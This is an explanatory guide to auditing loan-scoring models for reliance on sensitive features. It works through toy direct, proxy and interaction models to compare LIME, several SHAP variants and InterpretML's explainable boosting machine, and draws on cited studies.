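LIME draws its artificial applicants at random, so two runs on the same person give somewhat different coefficients. Halving this noise takes four times as many samples. In the interaction model, the standard deviation of the coefficient on G between runs is about 0.006 with the default 5,000 samples and about 0.04 with 100.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation for a random forest fitted to the Adult census data. Patel ran LIME five times on the prediction for each of 120 people, with binning turned off. The median rank correlation between two runs' feature orderings was 0.944, where 1 means an identical order. For SHAP it was 0.997, though the two methods did not have equal computing budgets. The top three features were usually the same from run to run, so the instability mostly affected lower-ranked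 features, which may well include a sensitive feature with a small effect.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each per case, with the same number of samples, and counted how many of the top-ranked features kept a reliable order. With random forests, LIME's count was lower than SHAP's in every case in two datasets, and in 84% and 64% of the cases in the other two.

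Repeat runs on the same data and model show how much LIME's coefficients vary by chance, and a difference has to be larger than that to be meaningful. Patel tested this by rounding people's ages in six different ways before passing them to the same model. LIME's coefficient on age changed every time, but the change was larger than the variation between runs on unaltered data in only two of the six conditions. An auditor who compares the coefficient on sex before and after a model update also needs to know how much it varies between repeat runs. Setting LIME's random seed makes a result reproducible but hides this variation, so the auditor should use several seeds and report the spread.

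Agreement between runs does not show that a coefficient is right. At the default settings, nearly every run on the interaction model gives a value within 0.01 or 0.02 of −0.14, so repetition would only make the auditor more confident in the misleading negative sign.

### Poor local fit

LIME returns R² with every explanation, along with the surrogate's score for the applicant. In the interaction model, an auditor could have seen the problem from either value. At the default width, R² is 0.13. The surrogate scores the applicant at 0.45, which would be a refusal, while the model's score of 0.6 is an approval. An auditor should discard an explanation whose surrogate would make the opposite decision from the model.

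A mediocre fit is common in practice. The median R² in Patel's experiment was 0.545, and about a fifth of the explanations had an R² below 0.5. With LIME's default binning turned back on, the median rose to about 0.62. A typical explanation therefore left roughly 40% of the local variation in the model's scores unexplained, and that part could include reliance on a sensitive feature. R² also doesn't reflect every change in the coefficients. When Patel rounded age most coarsely, the coefficient on age moved by more than its run-to-run noise, but the median R² stayed almost the same.

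A more flexible surrogate, such as a small decision tree, could represent the interaction between group and credit record. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports from experiments on eight datasets that linear surrogates were very stable but too simple, while more expressive ones could fit better but gave explanations that varied between runs. An auditor who suspects an interaction with one feature can avoid this trade-off by running flip tests separately for each value of that feature.

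### Artificial people unlike any real ones

LIME draws each feature separately, so, like the flip test, it can create combinations that are rare or impossible in reality. In the loan data, home owners from group 0 and non-owners from group 1 together make up only 10% of real applicants, but half of LIME's artificial ones. Amoukou and Brunel point out that a model may not behave the same way on such samples as on real data. This is not a problem for the three loan models, whose formulas apply to every combination of features, but it can distort the explanation of a model fitted to real records.

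LIME's standard output doesn't show this problem, so the auditor has to save the artificial applicants and count how many closely match a real one. If many don't, the auditor can refit the surrogate without the unmatched applicants and see whether the coefficient on the sensitive feature changes.

But if so many artificial applicants were removed that only home owners from group 1 and non-owners from group 0 were left, G and H would always have the same value. The direct and proxy models both score those owners at 0.7 and those non-owners at 0.3, so nobody could tell the two models apart using a surrogate fitted to that sample.

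## Running SHAP and reading its values

SHAP attributes to each feature a share of the difference between an applicant's score and an average score. The auditor chooses whose scores go into the average, and this choice can change an attribution as much as the kernel width can in LIME.

### Dividing a joint payoff

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula behind SHAP in 1953. It gives each participant in a joint effort, called a player, the average of what they add when players join one at a time in random order.

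*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the example of a landlord who owns a field but doesn't work it, and landless peasants who do. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth $60 if one works and $90 if both do. The three people arrive one at a time in random order. If the landlord arrives first, they add nothing, because nobody is there to work the field. They add $60 if they arrive second and $90 if they arrive last. The three positions are equally likely, so the landlord gets the average, (0 + 60 + 90)/3 = $50, and the peasants get $20 each.

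The general formula for player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of players that leaves out i, including the empty set.

- n is the number of players, and |S| is the number in S.
- v(S) is what the players in S can earn without the others.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what player i adds by joining them.
- The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

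Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, explains in plain terms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- **Dummy player:** a player who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same players take part in two games, their shares of the combined proceeds are the sums of their shares in each game.

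Serrano illustrates dummy players with a 100-seat parliament where one party holds 90 seats and five parties hold two each. The large party can pass any bill alone, so the others have no power and a Shapley value of zero. Serrano considers additivity the axiom with the least ethical content, since it mainly keeps the calculation simple.

SHAP treats features as the players in a cooperative game. The Shapley axioms therefore ensure that credit is divided fairly among features, which is unrelated to whether the model treats applicants fairly.

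### Turning a prediction into a game

The formula requires a value for every set of features. To calculate each set's value, SHAP uses background data, a collection of reference applicants. It copies the applicant's values for the features in the set into each reference applicant's record, leaving the other features unchanged, then runs the model on the altered records and averages the scores.

Interventional SHAP fills in the absent features without regard to the values of the ones it keeps. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values typical of people who have the same values for the kept features. The two methods give different results when features are correlated.

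This example uses the direct model, 0.3 + 0.2G + 0.2H, and an applicant from group 1 who owns a home. The background data is all applicants, half of whom belong to group 1 and half of whom own homes.

| Features kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| G | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| H | 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| G and H | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 |

If G joins first, it raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.6. If G joins after H, it raises the average from 0.6 to 0.7. G adds 0.1 in either order, so its attribution is 0.1, and H's is also 0.1. The length of the credit record never changes the score, so its attribution is zero. The attributions add up to 0.2, the difference between the average score of 0.5 and the applicant's score of 0.7.

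LIME gave G a coefficient of 0.2 for the same applicant. The two results are consistent, but they use different baselines. LIME's coefficient is the difference in the model's output between group 1, the applicant's group, and group 0. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, which is 0.5 for G. For a weighted sum, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, which is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. An auditor who compared the two numbers directly could wrongly conclude that LIME had found twice as much reliance on G.

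In the interaction model, a feature's effect depends on the order in which features are added. An applicant from group 1 without a long credit record scores 0.2, compared with an average of 0.5. Fixing only G at the applicant's value gives an average score of 0.4, and fixing only the credit record gives 0.5. G therefore lowers the score by 0.1 if added first and by 0.3 if added second, and its attribution is the mean of these effects, −0.2. The credit record gets the remaining −0.1. A flip test shows a much larger difference of 0.6, because the same applicant would score 0.8 in group 0. The SHAP value is smaller because half of the reference applicants are also in group 1, and because SHAP assigns part of the joint effect to the credit record.

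### Choosing the background data

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that an attribution relative to a group of reference applicants is the average of the attributions relative to each applicant in the group. Choosing the background data therefore means choosing the people with whom SHAP compares the applicant. The table shows how this choice changes G's attribution in the direct model for a home owner from group 1, who scores 0.7, and a non-owner from group 0, who scores 0.3.

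| Background data | Question | Attribution of G, group 1 owner | Attribution of G, group 0 non-owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Why does this score differ from the average? | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Approved applicants | Why does it differ from a typical approved score? | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| The other group | Why does it differ from the other group's scores? | +0.20 | −0.20 |

About 91% of the applicants the direct model approves belong to group 1. Compared with them, the group 1 applicant's membership is typical, while the refused applicant's membership of group 0 accounts for half of the shortfall.

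When a reference applicant belongs to the same group as the applicant being explained, it adds zero to G's attribution, because swapping identical values changes nothing. If the background data contains only that group, G's attribution is therefore zero no matter how much the model relies on G. If the background data is instead a single copy of the applicant with only the group changed, SHAP gives the same result as a flip test.

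Merrick and Taly's example of a moving company shows how an unbalanced background can mislead. The company's model recommends only men who are good at lifting. In the data, 90% of applicants are men, and half of all applicants are men who lift well. For one of these men, who scores 1, interventional SHAP attributes 0.45 to lifting and only 0.05 to sex. The model requires both, but sex gets little credit because most other applicants are also men. For a woman who lifts well and scores 0, SHAP attributes −0.7 to sex. An auditor who explained only successful applications would miss most of the evidence.

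Merrick and Taly also examined a model that predicted loan defaults at Lending Club, an online lender. It gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, which would have meant a refusal. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio had attributions of about zero when the borrower was compared with all applicants, but 0.02 to 0.03 each when the borrower was compared with accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons.

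The choice of comparison group matters legally because American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them of their right to ask for them. Regulation B's official interpretations describe comparisons with applicants at or just above the passing score, as well as with all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested the first approach on simulated credit records. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had barely passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between random and similar people changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals, while replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the data changed it for only about 7%.

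Comparing a refused applicant with approved applicants usually fits a complaint about a refusal, and comparing them with the other group fits a complaint about unequal treatment. The auditor should choose the background data for this comparison before seeing the results, and report its average score along with the attributions.

### Computing the values

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, and each requires running the model on every background record. The loan data has three features, so it has eight sets. With 20 features there are about a million sets, so explaining one score with 100 background records would take about 100 million runs. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values by default for up to eight features and approximates them for more.

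**KernelSHAP** works with any model. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered applicants, coded with a 1 for each feature that keeps the applicant's value and a 0 for each one filled in from the background. The difference lies in the weights. KernelSHAP gives a set S the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the regression coefficients equal to the Shapley values when the regression includes every set. With ten features, a set that keeps one feature or nine has 70 times the weight of a set that keeps five. LIME instead gives the most weight to near-copies of the applicant.

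The weight is infinite when the set contains no features or all of them, which forces the weighted sum to match both the average score and the applicant's score exactly. LIME's surrogate could miss the applicant's score, and in the interaction model that mismatch was a useful warning sign. SHAP's attributions always add up correctly, so the auditor cannot tell from their sum that a feature's effect depends on other features.

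KernelSHAP saves time by evaluating a random selection of sets. According to the SHAP documentation, the default number is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. That covers every set when there are 11 features or fewer, but only 0.2% of them when there are 20. With 100 background records, KernelSHAP still needs about 200,000 runs of the model per applicant, compared with LIME's 5,000.

**TreeSHAP** calculates exact SHAP values for decision trees and for models that add up many trees, without going through every set of features. The score at the end of a branch depends only on the features tested along it, so TreeSHAP calculates each branch's contribution from those features alone. It then uses additivity to sum the results over all the trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the running time as proportional to TLD², for T trees with L leaves each and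 a depth of D. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is about a million steps, whereas a model with 50 features has about a quadrillion sets. TreeSHAP has an interventional mode and a mode that follows the training data's path through the tree. The two can disagree when features are correlated, so the auditor should select a mode explicitly and name it in the report.

One recent improvement to KernelSHAP's sampling is paired sampling, which evaluates each random set of features together with the set of features left out. *Shapley Values* (2025) analyzes this technique, and the *kernelshap* package uses it. When no more than two features interact at a time, the errors within each pair cancel, and the estimates are exact once the sample contains enough different sets. Paired sampling would therefore give exact estimates for all three loan models, but it could leave some error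 in a model that combined sex, age and income in a single rule.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes never evaluating the same set twice, so the error falls to zero as the sample approaches the full list of sets. The method also estimates how uncertain each value is, which would help an auditor tell a small attribution for race from sampling noise.

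### Sampling error and how to report it

The improved estimators reduce only the error from sampling sets of features. A second error comes from sampling the background data, and it affects TreeSHAP too. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems and a single reference or a summary for larger ones. If an auditor uses the same 100 background records, TreeSHAP returns identical values on every run, but another 100 records would give different values.

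Merrick and Taly's averaging result provides a simple way to measure this error. The auditor calculates the attribution relative to each of N randomly chosen reference applicants and reports the 95% confidence interval

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation)/√N.

In the direct model, the attribution of G for a group 1 applicant is 0.2 relative to each reference from group 0 and zero relative to each one from group 1. The standard deviation across references is 0.1, so averaging over 100 references gives an interval of about 0.10 ± 0.02, and averaging over 1,000 gives 0.10 ± 0.006.

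The error can be much larger in real data. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. With 100 references, the hour of day had an attribution of −10 rentals (interval −36 to 15). With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate probably had the wrong sign.

A precise mean can hide large attributions in opposite directions. The hour of day had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, even though its mean attribution was close to zero. The auditor should therefore report the spread of the individual attributions as well as the interval for their mean.

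Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the output explained, the feature grouping, the background data, the method for filling in absent features, the number of samples and the random seeds. Their sample entry for a credit model describes TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records as having no sampling error. This is true only relative to those records, so an audit report should add the confidence interval.

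### Probabilities and log-odds

SHAP values have the same units as the model output the auditor chooses to explain. For many boosted-tree models, the default output is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. In the direct model, the attribution of 0.1 on the probability scale becomes 0.42 in log-odds. An auditor who read 0.42 as 42 percentage points would overstate the effect about fourfold.

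The same change in log-odds also changes the predicted probability by different amounts for different people. Adding 0.4 raises a probability of 50% to about 60%, but raises 90% only to about 93%. A borderline applicant could lose a loan because of an attribution that would make little difference to a strong applicant.

The auditor also can't convert finished attributions between log-odds and probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the average of the two probabilities is 74%. SHAP values start from the average prediction, so the auditor has to run SHAP again to get attributions on the other scale. Attributions in probabilities are easier to compare with an approval gap.

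As with LIME, the auditor can also explain the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0. The direct model approves 55% of applicants. For the home owner from group 1, G and H each get an attribution of 0.225, although flipping either one alone would not change the decision.

### Race coded as several columns

Many models take race as one-hot encoded columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. SHAP gives each column its own attribution. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, note that when a loan decision is racially biased, SHAP may give an applicant one positive attribution for being White and another for not being Black. They add up the columns' attributions, keeping the signs, to estimate the total effect of race. An auditor who looked only at the column with the largest attribution could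 underestimate that effect.

Adding up the race columns' SHAP values is a good first step, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum can differ from the value race would get as a single player. Suppose a model subtracts 0.3 only when the White column is 0, the Black column is 1 and income is low, and SHAP compares a Black applicant on a low income with a White applicant on a high one. All three columns must change before the score does, so each gets −0.1, and race gets −0.2 in total. If the auditor treats the two race columns as a single player, race and income get −0.15 each.

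Swapping the columns together also avoids made-up applicants with two races or none, and reduces the number of sets. In data on home equity loans, Sudjianto and Burakov combined 21 fields into six groups. This cut the number of sets from about two million to 64, which was few enough to calculate exact values for every comparison. But a group's attribution doesn't show which field within it was responsible.

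### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot explains one person's score. It starts at the average score of the background data and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches the person's score. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, use a waterfall plot to explain a child's predicted risk of a urinary tract infection, and a bar plot to rank the features by their average absolute attribution over all the children.

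A bar plot shows how much a feature moves scores but not whom it helps, because it ignores signs. The average absolute attribution of G is 0.1 in both the direct and interaction models, so the bars are the same length. A beeswarm plot, which has one dot per person for each feature, would distinguish the two models. If the dots are colored by group, the plot for the direct model shows all of group 1 at +0.1 and all of group 0 at −0.1. The plot for the interaction model shows half of each group at zero, the rest of group 1 at −0.2, and the rest of group 0 at +0.2.

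## Deciding how SHAP should treat correlated features

When features are correlated, SHAP can fill in the absent ones from the background data in two defensible ways. Suppose SHAP fixes G, the applicant's group, at 1. It can draw home ownership from all applicants, half of whom own a home, or only from group 1, where 90% do. This choice determines whether G gets an attribution when the model doesn't use G but does use a proxy for it.

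### Two definitions of an absent feature

Let f be the model and S the set of features that SHAP keeps. The applicant's values for those features are x_S, and X_rest stands for the values of the other features in the background data. The value of S is then one of the following:

- **Interventional SHAP:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- **Conditional SHAP:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

E means the average over the background data. In the second formula, the average covers only people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. The rest of the Shapley calculation is unchanged, and both versions give the same values when the features are independent. Many papers call the first version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the second "observational" or "on-manifold".

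The table shows both versions for a homeowner from group 1, who scores 0.7 in both the proxy model and the direct model.

| | Proxy model, interventional | Proxy model, conditional | Direct model, interventional | Direct model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, nothing kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score, G kept | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Average score, H kept | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
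| Average score, both kept | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Attribution of G** | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Attribution of H** | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the proxy model, conditional SHAP gives G an attribution of 0.08, even though the model's formula does not contain G. When G joins first, the average prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.66 because most members of group 1 own homes. When G joins after H, it adds nothing, so its attribution is the average of 0.16 and 0.

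Interventional SHAP clearly distinguishes the two models, giving G 0 in the proxy model and 0.10 in the other, but the 0 does not show that the proxy model uses home ownership as a stand-in for group. Conditional SHAP detects the proxy but barely distinguishes the models. If everyone in group 1 owned a home and nobody in group 0 did, it would not distinguish them at all, because G and H would each get 0.10 in both.

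Conditional SHAP can give an unused feature such as G a nonzero attribution without breaking the dummy player axiom. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains that the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the model. G is not a dummy in the conditional game because conditioning on G changes the average score.

### The argument for interventional SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into a program. Real characteristics may change together, but an operator can change the entry for group without changing the entry for home ownership. Janzing and colleagues therefore argue for ignoring the correlation when the goal is to find out what causes the program's output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional formula and used the interventional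 one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional formula is the correct one and that attempts to "improve" the approximation were a mistake.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) warn in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that conditional SHAP may give a large attribution to a feature even when the model complies with a requirement not to use it. This could lead an auditor to accuse the model's owner wrongly. In their model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the predictions, but conditional SHAP gave them non-zero attributions. They also think the proof that Shapley values are unique is of little use here, since each way of defining v has its own unique solution.

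This argument is convincing when the complaint is that a bank used race or sex as an input, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about proxies.

The experiments in the same paper by Janzing and colleagues add little support for interventional SHAP. It came closer than conditional SHAP to the correct attributions for linear models, but they defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the average. That is the formula for interventional SHAP in a linear model, so conditional SHAP could not have done better.

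### The argument for respecting the data

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) argues that ignoring correlations can produce very wrong explanations. In one simulation with ten features, standard KernelSHAP had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the paper's best method. However, the paper measured error against the exact conditional values, so this test was as one-sided as the one on linear models.

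The choice can reverse an explanation. Their real example used a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, KernelSHAP reported that one group of features lowered the predicted risk more than any other group, while the method that allowed for correlations reported that the same group raised it the most.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that interventional SHAP, like LIME, can give misleading results because it runs the model on unrealistic cases. They tested this on artificial data with 20 features that normally agree with one another, and on outliers whose first five features disagree with the rest. Interventional SHAP failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and two thirds when there was more. Conditional SHAP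 made far fewer errors.

This test was harsh on interventional SHAP because the outliers in that data are cases that break the usual correlations, and interventional SHAP creates such cases when it mixes records. In a credit model, the harm from this mixing depends on how erratically the model scores rare combinations of features.

Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The adjusted model made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases. Interventional SHAP's overall value for sex fell to zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both models. The zero correctly reflected that the adjusted model did not use the sex field. But an auditor who took it to mean that the model treated women better would have been mistaken, because hardly any predictions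 had changed.

A practical drawback of conditional SHAP is that it requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Sundararajan and Najmi show how a simple approach can fail when it averages over people who exactly match the applicant on the features SHAP has fixed. If nobody else has the same income, age or debt, fixing any one of these features leaves only the applicant to average over. Every feature then gets the same attribution, regardless of the model.

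Common ways to estimate conditional Shapley values are to average over similar people or to assume a standard distribution such as the bell curve. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead tries large models made for tabular data. Measuring the uncertainty in the results is still difficult. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two packages for conditional values, shapr and xplainfi, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between versions of Shapley values a catch-22, because the conditional version requires this extra modeling and the other relies on unrealistic data.

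### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They fitted a model of loan default to Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset the features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, because conditional SHAP had spread credit to correlated features that the model did not necessarily use, and changing an unused feature does not affect the prediction.

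They then simulated patients' responses to a drug, using 40 of 1,000 genes as the true causes. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the true genes, because the fitted model had used some genes from correlated groups and left out others. This makes conditional SHAP more useful to a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response rather than which genes the model used.

Auditing for direct reliance is like the loan experiment because it concerns one particular model, while auditing for proxies also concerns correlations in the population. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP to detect reliance on a sensitive feature that the developer left out. They tested a mortality model with four inputs on health survey data from 25,535 people, and included body mass index in the SHAP analysis even though it was not an input. Conditional SHAP gave body mass index a share of the credit.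 An auditor could similarly add race to a bank's data. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

Work from 2026 mostly accepts that both versions are legitimate. *MCIR* (2026) says they disagree because they measure different things, not because Shapley values fail. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated. It tested a related attribution method on the Adult census data and found that the two ways of filling in features gave feature rankings with a rank correlation of only 0.55 to 0.65. About two thirds of the top three features were the same.

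Refitting a model may change which of two correlated features appears to matter more, because equally good models can rank them differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that conditional SHAP does not remove this instability when the two features have symmetric causal roles.

### Separating direct from indirect effects

Correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether group membership affects home ownership or something else, such as where people grew up, affects both. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes causal SHAP, which takes the cause of the correlation into account. It calculates how the average score would change if someone set a feature to the applicant's value and the features that depend on it changed in response. It then splits each attribution into a direct effect, through the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect,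 through other features.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, make a simpler change. Ordinary SHAP averages over every order in which features can be added, while asymmetric SHAP uses only orders that fit a chosen sequence. If causes come first, a cause gets the credit for the information it shares with its effects. The table gives G's attribution for the same home owner from group 1.

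| Version | Assumption or order | Proxy model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Group affects home ownership | 0.08, all indirect | 0.14, of which 0.10 direct |
| Causal | Something else affects both | 0 | 0.10, all direct |
| Asymmetric | G before H | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Asymmetric | H before G | 0 | 0.02 |

If group affects home ownership, causal SHAP detects the proxy and distinguishes the two models. But if the correlation instead has a common cause, the proxy model's result changes from 0.08 to 0, although the model and the data are the same. The auditor therefore has to justify the causal assumption with outside evidence. Popoola and Sheppard argue that this limitation is general, because observational data alone cannot establish whether explanations are fair.

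*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives another reason to use causal knowledge. Two unrelated causes of the same outcome can become correlated among people who share that outcome, which statisticians call collider bias. For example, if people can buy a home with either a high income or an inheritance, homeowners with low incomes are more likely to have inherited money than those with high incomes. Conditional attributions can pick up such correlations, and correcting for them in the paper made some associations disappear or change direction.

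Analysts rarely have a full causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The method of Heskes and colleagues needs only a partial order, such as sex and age before education and income, plus a judgment about whether correlated features at the same level influence each other or share a common cause. They also show that conditional SHAP values can be split into direct and indirect parts. All of G's 0.08 in the proxy model is then indirect, while 0.06 of its 0.10 in the direct model is direct. This distinguishes the models without a graph, but the indirect part measures correlation and may not be causal. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) provides software based on the same idea.

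When asymmetric SHAP puts G first, G's attribution is the average score of the applicant's group minus the overall average. The difference between the two groups' attributions is therefore the approval gap, 0.32 in the proxy model and 0.36 in the direct model. An auditor can calculate that gap without SHAP, so the method is more useful for showing how a gap arises. In Frye and colleagues' census model, sex had a fairly small value under ordinary SHAP but the largest of any feature when asymmetric SHAP placed it before marital status, occupation and working hours.

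Putting the sensitive feature last tests whether it still matters after accounting for legitimate reasons. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions. In one, the university admitted fewer women only because more women applied to a competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Men made up a similar share of those admitted in both cases, 62% and 64%. When department was placed before gender, gender's value was about zero in the first case but not in the second.

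This test assumes that department choice is legitimate. If a department had discouraged women from applying, placing department choice first would have hidden that. Values for individual people can also be misleadingly small. In the direct model, G gets only 0.02 for a home owner from group 1 when H comes first, because home ownership already makes membership of group 1 likely. G gets −0.18 for a home owner from group 0, so the auditor should compare people from both groups.

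The order can also change attributions when the features have no causal link. In the interaction model, G and R are independent, but placing G first shrinks its attribution from −0.2 to −0.1 for an applicant from group 1 without a long credit record. Heskes and colleagues found the same weakness in a similar example and recommend symmetric values when the causal order is uncertain.

### Matching the version to the question

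To test for direct reliance, the auditor should use interventional SHAP and confirm the result with flip tests. A non-zero conditional SHAP value for race is not evidence that a model uses race as an input.

Conditional SHAP is useful for screening for proxy reliance because it can attribute part of a prediction to a sensitive feature that the model doesn't use. The auditor then needs to find out which inputs are responsible. If there is good evidence for the causal order of the features, causal SHAP can measure how much of the sensitive feature's effect passes through those inputs.

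The software's default may not match the question:

| Software | Default |
|---|---|
| SHAP's KernelExplainer | Interventional |
| SHAP's TreeExplainer, with background data | Interventional |
| SHAP's TreeExplainer, without background data | Tree-path mode |
| shapiq's TreeExplainer | Tree-path mode |
| shapr | Designed for conditional values |

According to SHAP's documentation, the tree explainer's default setting is "auto", so the method depends on whether the auditor supplies background data. shapiq, another Python library, uses the tree-path mode by default. The R package shapr, which grew out of the work by Aas and colleagues, also offers causal and asymmetric Shapley values.

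The tree-path mode fills in absent features using the shares of training cases that went down each branch. It accounts for some correlations, but it isn't a substitute for conditional SHAP. A tree for the proxy model would never split on G, so G's attribution would be zero. For the direct model, our home owner's attribution for G would be 0.14 if the tree split on G first and 0.06 if it split on H first, even though both trees give every applicant the same score. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP's error was 1.18, the same as KernelSHAP's.

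### Testing for a proxy directly

An auditor who knows the group membership of a sample of applicants can test for proxies without conditional SHAP. The auditor fits a model that predicts group from the inputs other than G, then checks its accuracy on applicants it wasn't fitted on. In the loan data, home ownership predicts the group correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The comparison with guessing matters because if 90% of applicants belonged to one group, always naming that group would also be right 90% of the time. The AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model ranks a random member of group 1 above a random member of group 0, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.90 for home ownership and 0.50 for credit record.

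The auditor should test features together as well as separately, because several weak proxies can combine into a stronger one. If nine features each match an applicant's group 60% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, a majority vote of all nine matches the group about 73% of the time.

These tests show only that the inputs contain information about group, not that the bank's model uses it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that predicts group from the model's SHAP values instead of its inputs. If a bank scored applicants at 0.3 + 0.4R, home ownership would still reveal an applicant's group, but its interventional SHAP value would always be zero. Predictions of group from the SHAP values would therefore be no better than guessing, whereas for the proxy model they would be right 90% of the time.

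An auditor may be able to identify applicants' groups accurately from a proxy's SHAP values even when the proxy has little effect on scores. If home ownership had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.4, its SHAP values would reveal group just as accurately, but the gap in average scores between groups would be only 0.008. The auditor can measure the effect by shuffling home ownership among all applicants, which removes its correlation with group, and running the model again. The gap falls from 0.32 to zero in the proxy model, and from 0.36 to 0.20 in the direct model.

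## Fitting a transparent model with InterpretML

LIME and SHAP estimate how a black box uses each feature. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), InterpretML's own model, doesn't need such an estimate because the curve for each feature is part of the formula that produces the score. A bank can use an EBM in place of a black box, or an auditor can fit one to a black box's scores to study the black box. The curves show exactly how the bank scores people only if the bank uses the EBM to score them.

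### Building an EBM

An EBM is a generalized additive model, a kind of model that statisticians have used since the 1980s. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

- β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone.
- fⱼ is the shape function of feature j, the curve that gives the contribution of each of its values.
- fᵢⱼ is a table of contributions for a pair of features. The model includes only selected pairs.
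- g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. This is log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, and can be the score itself when the EBM predicts a score.

*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) compares each shape function to a lookup table that stores one value for each range of inputs. To score an applicant, the software looks up a value in each function and adds these values to the baseline.

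Fitting the functions takes five steps:

1. The software starts with flat curves. It fits a very small decision tree to the outcomes using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
2. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, always fitting the tree to the errors that remain. It then starts again with the first feature and repeats the cycle many times.
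3. It holds the curves fixed, ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and fits a table for each of the best pairs.
4. It repeats the process on resampled versions of the training data and averages the results.
5. It shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adds the difference to the baseline.

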